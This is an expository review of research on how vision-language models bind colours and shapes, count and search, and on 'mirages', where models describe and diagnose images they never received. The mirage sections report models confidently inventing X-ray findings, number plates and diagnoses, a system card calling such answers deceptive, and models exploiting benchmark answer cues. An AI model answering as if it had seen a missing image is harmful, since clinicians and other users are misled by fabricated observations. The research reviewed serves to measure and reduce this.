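A network could avoid binding errors by having a separate code for every combination of features. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) call this a conjunctive scheme in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. Eight colours and eight shapes would need 64 codes instead of 16, and whatever the network learned about red triangles would not carry over to other red objects. In a compositional scheme, all red objects share one code for red. This uses fewer codes and helps with new combinations, but the network then needs another way to track which features belong together.

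In 1980 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed that people register simple features across the whole scene at once but join them by attending to one place at a time. The main evidence is how long people take to find a target. They find a red T among black Ts about equally fast however many black Ts there are. If the other letters are red Ls and black Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, and each extra letter adds time. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) reanalysed human data on searches for a combination of features. Each extra object added 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. People were still right about 98% of the time because they could look for as long as they needed.

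People sometimes report illusory conjunctions, such as a red square in an image of a green square and a red circle, when they have to answer quickly or are attending to something else. Not everyone accepts that attention moves from object to object. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Like Attention?* that a limited-capacity process that handles all objects at once could also make search times rise with the number of objects.

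### Search and counting

Campbell and colleagues predicted that vision-language models, which process a whole image in parallel, would make the same errors as people in a hurry. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two kinds of search, with 4 to 50 distractors in each image. When colour alone identified the target, as with a green circle among red ones, every model was always right. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as more were added. The same happened with three-dimensional spheres and cubes. The number of objects can't be the whole explanation, because adding objects didn't reduce accuracy in the colour search.

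The comparison with hurried people is loose, however, because the prompts included an instruction to describe each shape before answering, so the models could go through the objects one by one in writing.

In a counting test with up to 20 objects per image, accuracy was high for up to five objects and dropped sharply starting at six, close to the limit of what people can judge without counting. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, since identical objects draw on the same codes. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked for a description of each object followed by a total, and it is easier to lose track in a list that repeats "red circle" twelve times than in a list of twelve different things.

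### Feature triplets

The third test asked the models to list every object in a scene. To measure the risk of interference, Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The first two share a colour and the last two share a shape. A model that pairs the features wrongly may report a yellow X.

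The picture shows a green X, a yellow triangle and a green triangle. The wrong list "yellow X, green triangle, green triangle" has the same feature counts: two greens, one yellow, one X and two triangles. The green triangle makes the mistake likely because it shares its color with the X and its shape with the yellow triangle. Looking for "triangle" therefore turns up both green and yellow, and looking for "green" turns up both an X and a triangle.

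Two scenes with the same number of objects can have very different numbers of triplets. If no two objects are identical, an object whose colour appears n_c times and whose shape appears n_s times is the middle member of

(n_c − 1)(n_s − 1)

triplets. Twelve objects that use every combination of three colours and four shapes form 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 triplets. Twelve objects that each have a colour and shape of their own form none.

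The scenes in this test had 8 to 15 objects. Errors increased with the number of objects and also with the number of triplets, as the interference account predicts. Four text-to-image models showed the same pattern when they drew scenes from descriptions. The test measured error as the number of edits needed to correct the model's list, which counts a missing green X as well as an invented yellow one. The results therefore show that shared features make descriptions worse, but they don't show how many errors were illusory conjunctions.

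Splitting the objects across separate images also helped. In a visual analogy task with three pairs of objects, GPT-4V listed all the features correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs were in one image and in 100% when each pair had its own image. It solved 91% of the analogies with a single image and 99% with separate images. This fits the interference account, but a separate image may also give each object more visual tokens, as with the cropped cars in InstaBind-Lite.

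### How newer models search

Models have had less trouble with feature binding since 2024, at least in small scenes. Wick asked models whether an image contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The table shows the results for the largest displays, which had 32 letters each, with 50 images per model.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 90% |
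| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

A score of 98% on 50 images means one mistake. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each added letter when the target was present and three more when it was absent. People's search times also grow with the number of letters, but they grow faster when the target is absent. Claude Opus 4.8 used a median of about five tokens for the whole task and did just as well, so long step-by-step reasoning is evidently not the only way to get these displays right.

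Almost all the errors in Wick's test were misses. GPT-4o's 50% came from answering "no" to nearly everything, so it failed to find the conjunction but did not report illusory ones. A model that combined the red of an L with the shape of a black T would have made the opposite mistake and reported a red T that wasn't there.

Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of error in three smaller models (two versions of Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B). They asked the models and 1,250 people to look for a yellow square or cube among up to 256 objects. When the other objects were yellow circles and blue squares, the models missed at most 9% of the targets, but they answered "present" more than half the time in the largest displays without a target. In a harder search with three features in three dimensions, the models missed many targets and almost never reported one that was absent. In the largest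 displays, they also missed about half the targets that differed from the distractors only in surface texture, even though finding these targets requires no binding. A wrong yes/no answer can therefore reflect a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" in crowded scenes.

One comparison in this study suggests that triplets explain the models' errors better than resemblance to the target does. In a search for a yellow square, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the yellow circles and blue squares with blue circles, which share neither colour nor shape with the target. The models made more errors, although people did not, and they tended to answer "present". Resemblance alone would predict an easier search. A yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square form a triplet that suggests the yellow square the models wrongly reported.

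Across 18 conditions, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. Some scenes are harder for any observer, so this correlation does not show that people and models fail for the same reason.

### How much of the pairing the encoder records

A model can only pair features correctly if its visual tokens contain the pairing. In *The Binding Problem in Vision Models* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues proposed a binding score to measure this. The score is based on principal angles, which describe how far the sets of directions that a network uses for different concepts overlap. They also built pairs of images with the same features joined in different ways, like the red square and blue circle above.

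The same group then gave binding a definition that does not depend on any particular geometry, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Let O be the list of which objects are present in a scene and Z the network's internal representation of it. The entropy H(O), measured in bits, is the uncertainty about the objects before one consults the network, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share of the uncertainty that the representation removes is

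β = (H(O) − H(O | Z)) / H(O).

The researchers generated scenes of 18 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. The uncertainty about the objects in a scene, H(O), was 39.9 bits. Knowing which colours and shapes were present would remove only 7.0 bits, and the rest depended on how those features were combined. To estimate H(O | Z), the uncertainty that remains given the encoder's representation, the researchers trained probes to recover the objects from the representations of DINOv2-Large, a widely used vision encoder. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so the estimates of β are lower bounds.

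The best probe recovered 48.5% of the information about objects from the encoder's summary token, a single vector for the whole image, and 92.2% from the full set of patch vectors. Vision-language models usually receive the patch vectors, so for simple shapes the encoder probably supplies most of what the language model needs to pair features correctly. The summary token matters more for models that match whole images to captions. For such models, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) distinguishes pairings that the model can match directly to a caption from those that only a trained probe can recover.

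The 92.2% score comes from one encoder and shapes that never overlapped. For three-dimensional scenes, the researchers combined the summary token with an average of the patches and adjusted the score to exclude what the features alone reveal. The adjusted score rose from 45.0% to 58.7% as they raised the camera and the objects hid less of one another. Huang and colleagues also caution that a probe may recover information that the rest of the model never uses.

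### Concept vectors and interference

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for the vectors that three open models use to represent visual concepts. To find the vector for red, they averaged the visual tokens covering red objects in many simple images, subtracted the average of all tokens and scaled the result to length one. They made one of these "concept vectors" for each of six colours and each of 36 combinations of colour and shape.

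To test whether a vector affects what the model reports, they replaced one concept with another. For a visual token h, a source concept A and a target concept B, the replacement is

h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B.

The product h · v_A measures how strongly the token expresses A. If A is red and the product is 5, the formula removes five units of the red direction and adds five units of the blue one. A background token that expresses almost no red hardly changes. In one demonstration, Qwen described a photograph of a red rose as if the rose were blue.

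The swap removes only part of the original red when the two vectors overlap. If their cosine similarity is s, then h′ · v_A = s(h · v_A), so a similarity of 0.4 leaves 40% of the red.

Savietto and colleagues tried 300 colour swaps on 60 photographs. They also swapped whole objects in drawings, for example a red square for a blue triangle. An object swap succeeded only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still described a third object correctly.

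| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful colour swaps | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Successful object swaps | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Similarity and accuracy, target present | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Similarity and accuracy, target absent | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.69 |

Vectors from ordinary trained probes worked far less well, changing the reported colour in only 3.7% of trials with Qwen and Gemma. The researchers had trained these probes to detect those same colours, so a direction that can be used to detect a colour is not necessarily one that the model relies on.

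The vectors were compositional. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than objects that shared neither, whichever colour or shape it was. Savietto and colleagues then ran a search task with 2 to 40 shapes and recorded, for each image, the similarity between the target's vector and that of the most similar distractor. The last two rows of the table give the correlation between this similarity and accuracy. When a distractor was very similar, the models missed targets that were present and reported targets that were absent, an error called an illusory conjunction. In their conclusion, Savietto and colleagues give the strength of these correlations as above 0.83, but this isn't true for Gemma when the target was absent.

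The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. The researchers grouped images of similar difficulty and correlated the averages, which removes the scatter between individual images. An image with 40 shapes is more likely than one with two to include a close match, so part of the effect may come from crowding. The swaps show that the vectors influence what a model reports, but the claim that overlap between vectors causes misbinding rests on the correlations.

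### Indexing objects by position

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that multimodal models process all visual tokens in parallel and suggests that they may misbind features because no explicit step selects a location. Training seems to produce such a step, though nobody designs it into the models. In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found signs of it in seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families.

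The basic task Assouel and colleagues used was to complete a caption. For an image with an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, the caption might begin "There is an orange triangle and a", and the correct continuation would be "purple triangle". They traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. The layer numbers are for Qwen2-VL.

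1. In layers 12 to 16, heads match the words "orange triangle" to the image and retrieve that object's position.
2. In layers 18 and 19, heads select the position of the object that the caption has not mentioned.
3. In layers 20 to 27, heads use the selected position to retrieve that object's colour and shape.

The researchers use the term "position IDs" for the vectors that represent these positions. The same vector can represent the left-hand object whatever that object is. In the Qwen models, position IDs mainly encoded an object's place relative to the other objects, not its place in the whole image.

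To identify the heads, Assouel and colleagues ran the model on the original image and on a copy with the two triangles in each other's places. They then copied the output of a single head from the second run into the first. If that head helps to select a position, the model should now repeat "orange". With M for the score that the model gives a word, the effect of the head is

s = [M(orange) − M(purple)] after copying − [M(orange) − M(purple)] before copying.

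A large positive value means that the head's output pushed the model towards the wrong triangle.

They also edited the position IDs themselves. In realistic computer-generated pictures of two coloured animals, they subtracted the vector for one position and added the vector for the other:

o′ = o + α(d_target − d_original),

where o is a head's output, d is the average output for a position and α sets the strength. This made the models name the colour of the other animal in more than 79% of cases, for every model and each group of heads. The figure is a best case, because the researchers tried many strengths and numbers of heads and reported the combination that worked best. A similar edit also had an effect on MSCOCO photographs.

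Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in an earlier version of *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, used the same idea to induce misbinding in Qwen2-VL. They swapped two objects' position vectors in the keys of the visual tokens, which attention heads use to select tokens, and asked the model for the colour of one shape. It gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of trials. The image was unchanged, so a wrong index alone is enough to make the model assign one object's colour to another.

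### How indexing fails

Position IDs also deteriorate without anyone editing them. Assouel and colleagues compared scenes whose objects shared colours and shapes with scenes whose objects were all distinct. For example, nine objects made from three colours and three shapes form 36 triplets, while nine objects with unique colours and shapes form none. When objects shared features, the models' internal states reflected the objects' positions less accurately, and the models completed fewer captions correctly.

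The researchers then took the average output of the selection heads from successful trials with distinct objects and inserted it into trials with shared features, matching the position of the missing object. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the two kinds of scene this closed.

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, after the repair | Share of gap closed |
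|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

In the 2025 version, a broader repair to Qwen2-VL closed about half the gap, raising accuracy from 89% to 94% on grids of nine objects and from 59% to 70% on grids of sixteen.

Changing the position IDs changed the number of errors, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the inserted vector came from trials with the same missing position, so it effectively gave the model the missing object's position. That would help with any difficulty in finding the object, including losing track of what the caption had already mentioned. Even then, Qwen2.5-VL 7B got more than a third of the answers wrong. Either the inserted vectors were imprecise or some of the errors arose at another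 step, perhaps when the model retrieved the colour and shape.

### Do the two explanations conflict?

Interference and indexing describe different parts of the same process. To find the position of a "green triangle", a model has to match the description against the image, and other green objects and other triangles partly match it.

A toy calculation shows how much shared features can matter. Suppose a head gives each object a weight of e^(2m), where m is the number of features that match. The green triangle matches on both features and gets a weight of 54.6. An object that matches on one gets 7.4, and an object that matches on neither gets 1. With 20 distractors that match on neither, the target receives 73% of the total weight. If the same number of distractors each match on one feature, the target receives 27%, and the retrieved position is mostly a blend of the distractors' positions.

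Measurements of attention are consistent with this. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on scenes with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape and a third shared neither. The model gave more attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared neither.

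The two explanations do conflict if interference means that the features of different objects blend in the image representation itself. Savietto and colleagues sometimes describe it this way, saying that models must resolve every concept in a single pass, without the serial attention that keeps objects apart in human vision. But the position IDs give models a way to keep objects apart, and the 92.2% that Huang and colleagues recovered from separate patches indicates that an encoder can preserve the pairings. At least for simple shapes, the errors more likely arise when the model looks up one object among similar ones.

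This link between the two accounts is still an inference. In the 2025 version, Assouel and colleagues say they do not know why position IDs deteriorate when objects share features. A direct test would vary the overlap between concept vectors and check whether the position IDs get better or worse.

### Models that point before they answer

If errors come from searching many similar objects at once, a model might avoid them by dealing with one object at a time. Some models, such as the open model Molmo, already do roughly this. Molmo can write the coordinates of each object before it gives a count. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, Molmo's attention was concentrated on the object whose coordinates it was writing. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the coordinates changed to match. If the replacement came from an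 object later in the sequence, Molmo continued from there and skipped the objects in between.

They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B. One answered directly, while the other first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour, as in "x1=4.3, y1=16.4, T, gray". For the search task, they trained both versions on 2,000 scenes of 50 letters with at most one target. Both were almost perfect on new scenes with one target. When the scenes had more targets, which should have made the question easier, only the version that listed the objects remained accurate. They concluded that the direct version had learned a statistical shortcut, such as relying on the usual mix of letters in scenes with a target.

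In the counting task, the models were trained on scenes with up to ten objects and tested on scenes with 11 to 15. The version that pointed performed well on these higher counts, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero on the highest.

Longer answers don't explain the difference. Results were worse when the answer still listed every colour and shape but had dots in place of the coordinates, and also when the coordinates came after each description. The best results came from stating the position before the features, which is the order in which the position IDs operate. Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5 7B showed similar trends.

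Haputhanthri and colleagues write that pointing "eliminates binding errors", a stronger claim than their measurements support. They scored yes/no answers and totals, so they did not count how often a model combined the colour of one object with the shape of another. The direct version's failures with extra targets look more like effects of a shortcut than illusory conjunctions. The clearest evidence about binding is that the trained model gave much less attention to distractors and more to the target. On real photographs, both versions did poorly even with object counts they had trained on, although the pointing version generalised better.

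Training also matters. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that tools for marking an image while counting let one mid-range model count fifty dots exactly, but most other models did no better or got worse. The untrained Qwen model likewise did very badly when Haputhanthri and colleagues asked it to count by pointing. Their method requires an exact list of every object in every training image, which a program can supply for drawings but not for most photographs.

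### From coloured shapes to medical images

All of these experiments used drawings, computer-generated scenes or everyday photographs, and researchers examined the internal states only of open vision-language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. If the findings carry over to chest X-rays, a model should swap an effusion in one lung with an opacity in the other more often than it swaps less similar findings, such as an effusion and a rib fracture. The two lungs look much alike, and effusions and opacities both appear as pale areas, so an X-ray with one on each side resembles the scenes with shared features.

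Feature binding is likely to differ in X-rays. A letter T has sharp edges and a plain background, while an opacity fades into the tissue around it, and the heart, ribs and lungs overlap. Fewer pairings were recoverable when objects hid one another, which suggests that this overlap could also make pairings harder to recover. If so, the encoder might lose a pairing before the language model searches for it, and neither better position IDs nor pointing would restore it.

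A model can bind features correctly and still make a laterality error. If it correctly links an effusion to the left half of the image, it still has to write "right", because radiologists name the patient's side. A model that skips this conversion produces the same wrong report as one that attached the effusion to the wrong lung, so left–right errors on X-rays or CT scans don't by themselves show misbinding.

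## Experiments that remove, rotate or flip the image

When a model names the wrong side, the mistake may come from the image or from associations with the words in the question. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the image while keeping the question the same. If a model calls a banana yellow whether the photograph shows a ripe one or a green one, its answer did not come from the image.

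Removing the image is a weaker test than swapping it. A model may guess that a banana is yellow without a photograph and also read "yellow" correctly from a photograph of a ripe one. Getting the same answer twice therefore shows that the model didn't need the image, but doesn't show that it ignored it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) requires a grounded answer to flip after an image swap and stay the same after harmless alterations.

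### Questions with no image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images that did not exist. The Stanford team wrote ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers sent only the text and did not mention that an image was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each response pointed out the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither.

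The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, confidently described a non-existent image more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro read a number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

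OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much lower rate for one version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded during training for admitting that it could not complete a task, including when a question referred to a missing image. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and classified 9% of this model's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for the older o3. The two studies used different questions, prompts and judging rules, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But the gap between OpenAI's two models suggests that training can greatly reduce mirages, at least on questions like those in CharXiv.

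Asadi and colleagues also examined which diseases a model invents. They asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose a missing image 200 times in each of five categories: chest X-rays, brain MRI scans, heart tracings, pathology slides and photographs of moles. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but it was far outnumbered by the total for all diseases, which included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

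The prompts' wording may have contributed to this bias. Each prompt stated that there was one attachment, called it "my" scan and asked for a "final diagnosis", which suggests that the patient has something to diagnose. In a separate example with a more neutral question, GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a missing chest X-ray. The experiment also covered only one model, and its results don't show how often models invent disease when they receive a normal X-ray.

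Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. They use "hallucination" for cases where a model adds unsupported details to a legitimate task, such as an extra person in a photograph. In a mirage, the model writes as if it had seen an image that it never received. What it writes can still be correct. If an X-ray fails to upload and the model reports "no pleural effusion", the patient may well have none, and checking the report against the real X-ray would reveal no mistake. Checking for errors is therefore not enough to catch mirages. When the image is missing, the model should ask for it.

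### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Let Q be a question, V its image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best possible model that uses them, and the difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. If I is small, training does little to make a model use the image.

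Training rewards looking at the image much more for some questions than for others. If 95% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow and each photograph shows the colour clearly, ignoring the photographs raises the average loss by only 0.29 bits per question about a banana's colour. If a model has to choose between a left and a right effusion and the two are equally common, ignoring the X-ray raises the average loss by a full bit.

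Ordinary training data also contains no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a model for answering one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had been given the image that would typically accompany the question. People often collect medical images that show something noteworthy, so this typical image may show disease. This would explain the bias in Gemini-3-Pro's diagnoses, though it remains a hypothesis.

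The proposed remedy first trains the connector to match questions with the right images. It then trains the language model to answer each question when it comes with the correct image, and to decline when it comes with a black image, a wrong image of the same general kind or an unrelated image. Across ten models, some trained more than once, mirage rates on invalid images fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. Most of the remaining mirages were responses to wrong images of the same kind, where the labels are also less certain. Two people checking a sample disagreed about 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 cases with black images.

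The training also made models refuse some questions that came with valid images. In four training runs of one model, the rate of these false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. A hospital would have to weigh the mirages avoided against the readable scans the model refused to describe.

### Benchmark scores without images

If models answer questions about missing images, they can also take whole benchmarks without them. Asadi and colleagues defined

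mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images as a percentage of its accuracy with them. A model that gets 60% right with images and 45% without them therefore scores 75%. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the upper end.

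Lucky guesses contribute to any mirage score. Random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right, so a model that is 75% accurate with the image would have a mirage score of 67% (50/75) even if it could only guess without the image. A high score is more informative when questions have many answer options.

To test how well a model could answer from text alone, researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. The model had no vision encoder and never received an image. On a private test set, it outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described features of X-rays.

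This result shows that many answers in ReXVQA can be guessed from the benchmark's wording. It doesn't mean that the small model could replace a radiologist, because the model had learned from 100,000 answers which options tend to be correct in ReXVQA, while the radiologists had only the X-rays and their training.

Benchmark designers often look for such giveaways by asking a model to guess without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that this check misses some of them. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the researchers said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when they left it out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the request to guess lowered its score in 23 subjects and raised it in five.

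They infer that a model has two ways of working, one in which it guesses cautiously and another in which it exploits hidden patterns while behaving as if an image were present. However, the guessing prompt also included an instruction to write out a reason, so the prompts differed in more than one respect. The comparison shows that the wording of a test without images affects its result, but not by what mechanism.

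### Leaked cues or ignored images?

If models can answer a benchmark's questions without the images, the questions contain cues to the answers. This is a fault in the benchmark, and it doesn't show that models ignore images when they have them.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found cues in the answer options that helped GPT-5 guess without the image. They used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians judged to require the image. Each had five options, so chance was 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without images and 66.3% with them. They then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's score without images fell to 20.0%, which suggests the original wrong options had been helping it guess, while its score with images rose to 90.9%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the original questions without images because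 it often refused to answer, which is the safer behaviour.

Asadi and colleagues accept part of the objection, writing that they do not claim models never use images. They reply that a grounded model should ask for a missing image, and that accuracy alone cannot distinguish visual understanding from good guessing. To make comparisons fairer, they propose B-Clean, which runs every candidate model without images, deletes each question that at least one of them gets right, and then tests the models on the remaining questions with images.

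The table gives their results for three benchmarks. The accuracies without images and the mirage scores are calculated from the counts they published for B-Clean.

| Benchmark | Model | No image | With image | Mirage score | With image, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 23.2% |
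| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 72.8% |

These counts conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that every model got more of its accuracy from text than from images. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its gain from images also exceeded its text-only score on MedXpertQA-MM. The discrepancy may come from separate test runs, but on these figures the strongest of the three models also depended most on images.

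B-Clean deletes a question if any model answers it correctly without the image, and it removed 74% to 77% of the questions. Lucky guesses would account for much of this. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer, because those are the ones every model gets wrong without the image. This may be why GPT-5.1's score on the cleaned MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from random guessing. That score doesn't measure how well the model reads ordinary microscope images.

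Results on the cleaned MMMU-Pro are good evidence that models use images. None of the three models had answered any of its 428 questions correctly without the image, but with it they got 67% to 73% right. After B-Clean, Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, and the other two models swapped places on two of them by margins of about two points or less.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed the images from POPE and two other benchmarks, and all seven open models they tested dropped to near chance. They then used an image generator to edit the POPE photographs, replacing the object in each question with something unrelated so that the correct answer was always "no". LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 63% of the time, and the best of six models did so 27% of the time. The models leaned more towards "yes" after the replacement than with no image at all,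 so the rest of the scene must have contributed to the wrong answers. For example, a picture of a baseball player makes a glove likely even with the glove edited out, so a wrong "yes" isn't always due to the language prior.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) made a comparison that is not possible with blind scores. They asked models yes/no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. In one swap, the new X-ray had the same label for the finding in the question, so a correct answer should stay the same. In the other, it had the opposite label, so a correct answer should change.

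The table shows how many originally correct answers changed after each swap. RAD-DINO, in the first row, is a vision encoder with a simple classifier for each finding. It receives only the image, without a question.

| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (vision only) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
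| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, so the X-ray had no effect on its answers. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the label changed. The other three language-based systems clearly used the X-ray, but each kept about half of its correct answers when the label reversed.

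The language prior probably doesn't explain all the answers that failed to change. The vision-only classifier doesn't use language, yet it still kept 40% of its answers. It may have misclassified the new X-ray, or the label may have been wrong. The same causes probably explain much of the failure in Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen.

When the researchers removed the X-ray, Gemma declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen answered and kept 64.3% of its previously correct answers. Yet both models used the X-ray when they had it. A high mirage rate therefore shows that a model fails to detect a missing image, but it doesn't establish that the model ignores the images it is given. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, Gemma usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

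A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, ahead of both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. Its score was raised by a group of questions in which the finding was always present, because it tended to answer "yes" and scored 91.8% on them. On questions that depended on the X-ray, Lotfinia and colleagues averaged the accuracy for "yes" and "no" cases so that a constant answer would score 50%. By this measure, Gemma led the text-only model by 10.4 points. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

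The researchers also covered the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 3.0% when they covered an equal area in a corner. For lung opacities, however, covering the marked area changed at most 4% of the correct answers from any system that used the image. A model may therefore use an X-ray without depending on the area that shows the disease.

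It is harder to test whether mirages also occur when a model has the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. Simple classifiers using the internal states of two models identified such answers on a radiology benchmark with 72% to 75% accuracy, and did much better when comparing matched pairs. But the label doesn't distinguish a model that ignored the image from one that read it correctly and would have guessed the same answer without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that some mirages come from guessing and others from a false internal picture, but leave a causal test to future work.

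### Rotated and flipped CT slices

Questions about anatomy make the language prior easier to isolate, because textbooks give a definite answer that may conflict with the image. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) introduced a benchmark called MIRP (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning). It uses 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans, in which a segmentation program located the organs, bones and vessels. The researchers rotated and flipped the slices at random and asked models questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions. In the prompt, the researchers instructed the models to answer from the image and not from anatomy.

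GPT-4o, Pixtral, Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 all scored about 50%, no better than chance. Wolf and colleagues then marked the answers to the left–right questions twice, first against the picture and then against standard anatomy.

| Model | Correct for the image | Correct for textbook anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.506 | 0.757 |
| Pixtral | 0.508 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.491 | 0.547 |
| Janus Pro | 0.490 | 0.493 |

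GPT-4o agreed with the textbook three times out of four. After the flips and rotations, the image matches the textbook about half the time, so a model that answered entirely from the textbook would score about 50% when graded against the image.

GPT-4o might also have agreed with the textbook because it recognised the liver in a flipped slice and answered from the patient's point of view, as radiologists do. But that wouldn't explain its difficulty with "above" and "below", which Wolf and colleagues defined only by the picture. Overall accuracy was also close to 50%, so its answers on "above" and "below" must have been near chance too.

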